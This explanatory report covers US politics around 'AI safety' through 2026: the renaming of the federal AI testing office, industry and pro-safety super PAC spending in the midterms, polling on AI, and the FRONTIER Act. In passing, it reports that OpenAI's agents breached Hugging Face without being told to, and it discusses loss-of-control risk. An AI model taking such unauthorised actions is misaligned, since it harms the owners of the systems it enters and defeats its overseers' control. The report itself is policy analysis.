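Vance's example of ideological AI was an image generator that had drawn George Washington as a Black man. Google's Gemini did produce such pictures in February 2024, because Google had tuned it to show a variety of people, and Google suspended the feature. Developers use similar techniques to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon and from saying something offensive, and they often call both "safety". Conservatives had also seen social media companies remove posts in the name of "trust and safety". They could reasonably ask which kind of safety a government institute would promote.

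But a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus doesn't depend on the model's politics. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and doesn't regulate which opinions a chatbot may express. The charge is harder to answer when one policy deals with both, as Biden's order did by combining red-team tests with commitments to equity.

### Big companies and the "Trojan horse"

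Vance also warned in Paris that an established company asking for safety rules might want them for its own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay comparing AI to a real creature in a dark room and saying he was deeply afraid. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to get the rules written to suit itself. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

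Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a few days later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when leading AI executives warned about the dangers of their own technology. Vance said that their calls for government oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". According to Stokel-Walker, Vance worries that burdensome regulation would make the biggest companies even more powerful by keeping smaller competitors out.

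Sacks and Vance have a point about costs, since a threshold that exempts start-ups today won't help a start-up that grows past it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law, which would make sense if audits protected them, but also if they thought audits were useful and affordable.

A company's motives don't show whether its proposal is good. It would be more useful to ask who has to comply, what compliance costs compared with training a frontier model, and whether a newcomer could use the same auditors. Large companies have often tried to weaken safety rules, too. Much of the industry opposed SB 1047, and technology executives reportedly phoned Trump before he postponed his order on model testing in May 2026.

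### Hoaxes and doomers

Trump has called warnings about AI's dangers a "hoax". Vance's optimism is milder. He thinks AI will make workers more productive and "will never replace human beings", as Stokel-Walker quotes him. "Doomer" is a common insult for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and people often apply it to anyone who wants strict rules.

There are good reasons to be sceptical of alarming predictions about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse. In August 2025 Sacks argued that doomers had expected one company's model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, but that the leading models had stayed close in performance.

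Neither example gives much reason to skip testing. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so its harmlessness is little evidence about models that can break into computer networks. Several companies could also have similarly capable models that are all dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so "hoax" poorly describes at least that danger. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that Anthropic had listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because lawyers list remote possibilities in prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits, but Anthropic is unlikely to have included it to attract investors.

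Much of the case for AI safety policy doesn't depend on expecting human extinction. A senator could think extinction very unlikely and still want someone outside the company to check whether a model can design a pathogen, much as passengers want aircraft inspected even though they almost never crash.

Democrats worry about the label too. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has said, "I am not a doomer." Staff for about a dozen Democrats objected when NOTUS called their bosses "critical" of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, has backed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, so a moderate who says "AI safety" may have to explain that they aren't proposing a ban.

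Some Democrats have been less cautious since the midterms. In December 2026 Trahan wrote openly of "standing up for AI safety", and argued that voters expected Congress to do more than "merely prevent an AI-induced disaster". She also mentioned jobs, attacks by bad actors, and who is responsible when an AI agent hurts somebody, all of which are easier to explain to a constituent than human extinction.

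### China

Vance believes that restricting American companies could give China the advantage, an argument Trump and Marco Rubio have also made. The word "safety" attracts this objection because some people use it to mean a long pause in training and others an annual audit.

Trahan considers the China argument "debunked" because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and California is still home to many of the world's leading AI companies. Her example shows that publishing a safety framework doesn't drive companies away, but SB 53 is too light and too recent to show what stricter rules would do. Her own proposal would let the government pause a model, and opponents could fairly say that California hasn't tested that power.

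The China argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about big companies. Safety rules that strengthened OpenAI and Anthropic would strengthen two of the companies America relies on to stay ahead. Vance could answer that companies with fewer rivals innovate less, so protecting them would eventually help China. That is possible, but it is an argument only against safety rules that exclude competitors.

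### One office, three names

The federal office that tests AI models has had three names in three years, so it is the best case for checking what the word "safety" changes. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to develop standards and tests for AI models. Its initial budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with the AI Safety Institute. The instructions dropped references to AI safety and AI fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". The institute had also narrowly avoided large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). As of May 29,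 2025, the planned name in that headline still included "Safety".

Five days later, on June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had long used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but gave no example of the censorship. Oddly, he named "national security", not "safety", as the justification, and then promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards".

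People disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a "sharp ideological divergence". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

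MacKenzie was closer to right about the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But Lutnick also gave it the new jobs of assessing foreign models, looking for backdoors in them, and helping protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Lobbying foreign governments against safety rules would have been awkward for an office with "safety" in its name.

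CAISI then signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and the agreements supported testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies could take part through a task force on AI and national security. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

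The third name has little to do with the dispute over safety. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which he considered "a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware. The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the name but gives no date for the change. The office had the new name by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used it.

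NIST describes CAISSI's duties almost exactly as Lutnick described CAISI's, but with "SI" in place of "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humans at practically every task, so Trump has given the office a more alarming name than the one he inherited.

| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | By October 12, 2026 |
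| Mandate | Standards and tests for AI safety | National security tests, foreign models, voluntary standards | Almost unchanged |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, until early 2025 | Two directors left during 2026 | Acting director |
| Budget | $10 million at first | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No change announced |
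| Published work | Tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models with Britain; draft guidance | Evaluations of Chinese models; research on testing methods | Guidance on handling incidents |

Axios suggested in 2025 that funding would reveal more about the administration's priorities than a new name. By that measure, AI testing did not become a higher priority. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the office still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, although it has agreements with more developers and far more capable models to test.

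The office's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. CNA reported that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. No reliable public record of staff numbers shows whether the office has grown or shrunk overall.

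The biggest loss may be public access to evaluation results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, but the ones NIST lists by name concern Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In August members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. NIST has released guidance under the office's newest name on preparing for incidents when companies train and evaluate models, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported that the office had stopped publishing research.

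Most of the instability, and the concern about unpublished reports, came in 2026, about a year after "Safety" was dropped from the name, so the first renaming probably didn't cause them. The change may even have helped the office survive by letting Republicans support it without defending a Biden project. But the planned name still included "Safety" days before the announcement, so at least some officials apparently tolerated the word. The renaming also didn't remove it from public debate. In November 2026, an Associated Press headline still called the office the "U.S. Center for AI Safety".

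### Britain keeps the work and changes the word

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The timing suggests that ministers wanted to please Washington, but doesn't prove it. The institute's chair said it had focused on security from the start.

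Britain's AI Security Institute kept a large budget after it dropped "safety" from its name, and it continued to study whether people can keep control of advanced AI. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. An institute can therefore keep working on safety under another name if its government keeps paying for the research. Britain's experience also suggests that the American office's problems came from its budget and management more than its name.

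### Do voters react to the word?

Researchers could measure the label's effect by describing the same bill to randomly chosen groups as an "AI safety", "national security", "child protection" or "accountability" measure, then comparing support among Democrats and Republicans. They don't appear to have published such an experiment. Advocates who claim to know which label works best are mostly relying on private polling or experience.

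In the closest survey, which covers chatbots, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about four reasons for adjusting what AI systems produce: to make it accurate, to keep it safe, to reduce bias, and to portray the world as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries. Support was weaker for reducing bias and for portraying an ideal world, especially in Germany. Americans supported all four more than Germans did.

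This fits the idea that "safety" loses support when people think it means correcting bias. But respondents were judging different goals rather than one policy under different names. Adjusting a chatbot's answers is also very different from requiring a company to test a frontier model. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected Republicans to accept moderation for safety more readily than moderation for fairness, because safety fits conservative ideas about security and protection. If they are right, the word "safety" need not be associated with the left.

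An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) weakens the complaint that alarm about extinction distracts people from present problems. They showed people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI, some about catastrophic risks. The catastrophic headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiment doesn't show whether frightening messages win votes for a bill.

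A policy's name can affect how much support and opposition it gets. In September 2013 pollsters for CNBC asked half their respondents about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act", which are the same law. "Obamacare" drew more opposition, at 46% against 37%, but also more support, at 29% against 22%. People could tell from the president's name which side they were on. The term "AI safety" doesn't yet seem to signal a side to most voters, though it might if Democrats used it constantly and Republicans kept attacking it.

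### What other words leave out

National security has been the most successful alternative to the "safety" label so far. That framing helped keep the testing office open under Trump. His June 2026 order asked developers to give the government early access to their models. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called the order a "fundamental shift" from his earlier approach. Republicans who dislike regulation may still want to know whether a model could help China or a terrorist.

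But someone looking for enemies may miss loss of control, which can happen without a hostile state or criminal. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. CAISSI's list of "demonstrable risks" includes cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The list isn't exhaustive, so officials could add loss of control, and the breach of Hugging Face demonstrated the risk.

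Less spectacular accidents also need different tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They could miss a serious mistake along the way. A test of whether a model can help a hacker might also miss such a mistake.

National security also brings secrecy. Some of it is necessary, because publishing a detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous. But voters can't reward or punish a government for test results they never see. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the administration's approach lets the executive branch make decisions about models and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told the Associated Press that moving the office closer to Trump could give it more prominence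 and perhaps more money.

Child protection attracts conservatives who distrust technology companies, and Trump's December 2025 order called for exempting child-safety laws from federal preemption. That exemption would not protect state rules on catastrophic risk, so adding a few child-safety provisions to a frontier AI bill might win votes but would leave the rest of the bill open to preemption.

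The word "accountability" covers accidents, because a company can be responsible for harm it never intended. But accountability works best when somebody can sue or fine the company afterwards, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. The word can also leave the government's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies are also hiring their own evaluators.

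Officials also discuss accidents in terms of "incident response." *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026), a presentation by NIST and CAISI staff, starts from the Action Plan's call to prepare for AI systems that fail and disrupt critical services. Incident response is already routine in cybersecurity, and it applies whether a hacker or a malfunction caused the problem. It mostly concerns what to do after something goes wrong, so it can't replace testing before release.

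Advocates can also leave "safety" out of a bill's title and define the danger precisely in its text. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. SB 53, which he signed, was called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The new title doesn't explain much of Newsom's decision to sign, because SB 53 also required less of companies. But it still requires developers to report injuries caused by loss of control over a model.

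## Did backing AI safety hurt or help candidates in 2026?

Backing AI safety does not seem to have lost candidates many votes in 2026, but there is little evidence that it won them many either. The AI industry spent heavily against one prominent supporter of safety rules, who narrowly lost a Democratic primary. Several other supporters won seats in November, but Democrats won almost everywhere that month, and candidates who attacked the industry mostly talked about data centers, not frontier models.

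### How money was meant to keep candidates quiet

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 the crypto industry spent $133 million on dozens of congressional candidates, according to Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* (2026). Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Brown lost, and other politicians could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry.

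A super PAC can influence many candidates by punishing one. Few voters choose a candidate for their position on AI, so promising compulsory safety tests wins few votes, while millions of dollars in attack ads could end a career. Zac Moffatt, who helps run Leading the Future, described its purpose more positively, telling Fox News that it supports "pro-innovation candidates" who want a national framework for AI (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

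Leading the Future gives to both parties through separate arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, although the main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. Josh Vlasto, who runs the network with Moffatt, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

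By November 2025, Weigel had noticed that most Americans owned no cryptocurrency and had little reason to care how Congress regulated it, whereas many were already angry about AI.

Supporters of regulation also had money. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to the Associated Press story *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026). Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed in June, attacked candidates the industry liked.

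By June, AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to an OpenSecrets count in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Leading the Future's spending at no less than $54 million. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, so supporters of regulation spent at least as much as their opponents. Both groups spent far less than Elon Musk (more than $445 million on the election) and Fairshake ($166 million).

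### What strategists told Democrats

In spring 2026, Democratic strategists advised candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026). Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative, saw "a chilling effect" on campaigns. He said a candidate had little to gain by risking $20 million of opposition spending, so "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing."

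Wilkins thought the advice foolish because polls showed strong support for regulation in both parties. But a policy can be popular without changing many votes, and a candidate in a close race has to worry about the advertising. Some Democrats ignored the advice. In February, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) had reported that a growing number of them were making AI regulation central to their campaigns.

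By September, Democrats were "loudly demanding" new AI rules, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the company had disclosed attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons.

The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee also changed its message. It publishes suggested messages online for outside groups because it can't coordinate with them privately. In October, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that these messages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human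 extinction.

The committee's favourite attack, however, was that Republicans had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Democrats were now talking about AI, but a candidate could repeat this attack without taking a position on testing frontier models. A pro-Trump super PAC attacked Democrats over their own links to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

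### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible emergency kill switch, so his campaign was the clearest test of frontier safety as an election issue. Leading the Future chose him as its first target.

It spent more than $8 million against him. Transformer noted that the advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, a data company that works for the government, and donations to him from the company's employees. Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including over $13 million from Public First's network. He lost the June primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

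The industry's money may have decided such a close race, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future spent almost as much as the groups supporting Bores.

The attack may have helped Bores by making him famous. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's chance rose from 61% to 68% over the same period, so some of Bores's gain probably came from other candidates weakening.

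Voters also weren't choosing between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation. Lasher promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" involved. Leading the Future stopped Bores from reaching Congress but did not get a reliable ally in his place.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reported, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said he would not give again. Other candidates could reasonably conclude that backing AI safety would attract expensive opposition in a primary, but that this opposition would also bring them allies and attention.

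### South Carolina and other contests

In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews. Graham received 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. NDTV Profit reported that the Leading the Future network spent more than $4.1 million on her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the figure at $4.8 million, including money from Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC. It mentions no spending by AI safety groups for Andrews.

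Industry money did not save Graham, but her defeat is weak evidence that voters wanted AI safety. Andrews campaigned on protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that she also presented Graham as a face of the data center boom. Voters could agree with all of this without having an opinion on audits of frontier models.

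These groups also spent money on several other races. The table combines figures from Miller and colleagues, NDTV Profit, Fox News, the Daily Caller News Foundation and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

| Candidate | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First: over $1.6 million for her in the primary | Narrowly won the primary |
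| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Leading the Future: over $1 million for her in the primary | Won the primary |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for her | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for him; Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Lost in November |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him and $300,000 for his opponent | Lost |
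| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida governor | Leading the Future: over $2 million for him | Won |

Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed, supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed, so a candidate it helped elect might still not support its funders' policies.

Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These figures are weak evidence of whose message was more popular, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. It backed several Trump-endorsed Republicans who already looked likely to win, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported in May. The two networks also spent most of their money in primaries. An Intercept analysis published just before the election, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone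 to contested general elections.

Public First's best results were wins by two state legislators known for AI laws, Scott Wiener in San Francisco and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Wiener wrote California's frontier safety law, but a Democrat was always likely to win in San Francisco. Rutinel made AI regulation central to his campaign and won a swing seat, so his victory is stronger evidence that candidates can safely run on the issue. However, the Colorado law he is known for dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risks.

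In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after publishing a strict AI plan and saying he did not fear retaliation from AI companies, according to The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s*. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also wanted to slow AI development, so the result doesn't prove that backing AI safety helps or hurts candidates.

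Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after campaigning against data centers and "Big Tech". The crypto super PAC Fairshake had helped to defeat him in 2024, but crypto money did not prevent his win in 2026.

### What voters decided about data centers

Voters had their most direct say on AI through local ballot measures on data centers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counted 41 measures, all but one of which ended in restrictions. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted to restrict data centers. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, placed financial and operational conditions on large developers seeking tax breaks.

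Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) warned against reading too much into the total. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only required approval for a data center or changed zoning rules. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes national bans, but its point is sound, because a few dozen towns that had organised a vote are not a representative sample of the country.

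Large majorities of voters nevertheless opposed building a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took hard-line positions against data centers won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas Governor Greg Abbott lost even though he had ordered a pause on data centers after courting them.

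Restrictions could slow the training of larger models if developers run short of computing power. But they don't require anyone to test a model, and a company can build elsewhere. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia.

### Did voters give a mandate for AI safety?

Many Democrats saw the midterm results as support for AI safety. Trahan argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats had to deliver them before 2028. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Miller and colleagues. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona went furthest, calling for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence as soon as the new Congress met.

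Their best evidence is an NBC News exit poll. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Daily Caller News Foundation put the overall figure at 56%. Two thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

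Those are large numbers for a subject that barely featured in the previous election. But the question combined AI with data centers, so nobody can tell how many respondents were thinking about frontier models. Some who called data centers a major factor may have wanted the jobs. The question also let people name as many major factors as they liked, so some may have chosen a candidate for other reasons and then agreed that AI mattered too. A bigger sample wouldn't solve these problems. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) used a poll of tens of thousands of voters with a margin of error of 0.6 points, but that precision doesn't show what respondents meant by "major".

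Few people chose AI when polls asked for a single most important issue. In an October New York Times/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem. Hashim and colleagues concluded that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI, although the few people who care most about it could matter in a close race.

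Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, kept to this view after the vote, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. He had no obvious reason to play down the issue, since he also thought the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. He was less careful about the industry's defeats. He called South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future had entered, but the group had also backed Flint and Buckhout, who both lost, and the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in a close race in Mississippi.

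The two kinds of poll are compatible, because AI can be one of many things that bother a voter without deciding their vote. On this evidence, Democrats can claim that voters accept AI regulation and dislike the industry, but not that voters elected them to impose safety tests.

There were also more obvious reasons for Republicans to lose. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad, or who said their finances had worsened since 2024, backed Democrats. Most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration measures had gone too far, and attacking Iran was wrong. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told Politico that the war and its effects at home were top factors, and that the party's association with "runaway AI" had not helped.

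These explanations overlap with concerns about AI. Someone angry about electricity bills may blame data centers, and someone worried about corruption may object to technology billionaires spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections. Hashim and colleagues thought AI mattered mainly by adding to these concerns, which already favoured Democrats. That makes AI useful in campaign speeches, but cheaper electricity or a scandal involving Democrats could weaken its appeal as an issue even if voters' views on frontier models stayed the same.

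### What a wave election can hide

Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate race since 1932. When a party gains that much, almost any position its candidates share will appear to have helped them.

Suppose every Democrat gained ten points regardless of what they said about AI. A candidate who promised safety tests would then win comfortably in a district Democrats had previously lost by five points, and supporters of AI safety might credit the promise. The swing could also hide any votes the promise lost, because a candidate it hurt by two points would still have won.

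Researchers could learn more by comparing candidates' margins. If Democrats who campaigned on frontier safety did better than Democrats who said nothing about it but had similar districts, funding and opponents, the issue probably helped. A separate comparison for candidates who campaigned against data centers would show whether that cause was more popular.

The national wave does not confound primary results, because all the candidates in a primary belong to one party. Bores lost his primary by about four points and Foushee narrowly won hers, both with generous help from Public First. Neither result suggests that supporting AI safety is ruinous or that it is enough to win.

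These results don't include candidates who took the advice to stay quiet, so Leading the Future may have achieved more than its record shows, particularly early in the year. But the threat seems to have weakened by November. Jacquez, who had warned of a chilling effect in the spring, now expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money, NDTV Profit reported.

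## What could the Congress elected in 2026 pass, and would it last?

The new Congress could pass a law on frontier models, but Democrats can't do it alone. They need at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. They also need President Trump's consent, unless many more Republicans join them to override a veto. The law's survival after 2028 would probably depend more on who could enforce it and whether it left state laws in place than on how many Republicans voted for it.

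### The votes

Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will have a 56 to 44 majority, their largest in 16 years (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). A Minnesota recount on December 3 gave them their 260th House seat by 317 votes (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Republicans have 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favoured in both (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*).

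| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

These numbers assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects. If Democrats won both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans, not 30, to override a veto.

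House Democrats could pass a strict AI bill even if 42 of them voted against it, so the Senate will probably decide how strict a final law is. Overriding a veto would also be harder in the Senate, where it would take a quarter of the Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House.

A bill can have overwhelming support in the House and still fail in the Senate. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who pays for the electricity grid upgrades that data centers need. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57-to-43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

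### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bipartisan proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty, each adding to the one before:

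- Every covered developer publishes a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model, and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also publishes a safety framework, follows it, and hires an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also hires a government-licensed verification organisation, which judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

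*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that about five companies would be in the top group.

Unlike Illinois's auditors, the verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept considerable risk. The company would choose its own verifier, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make.

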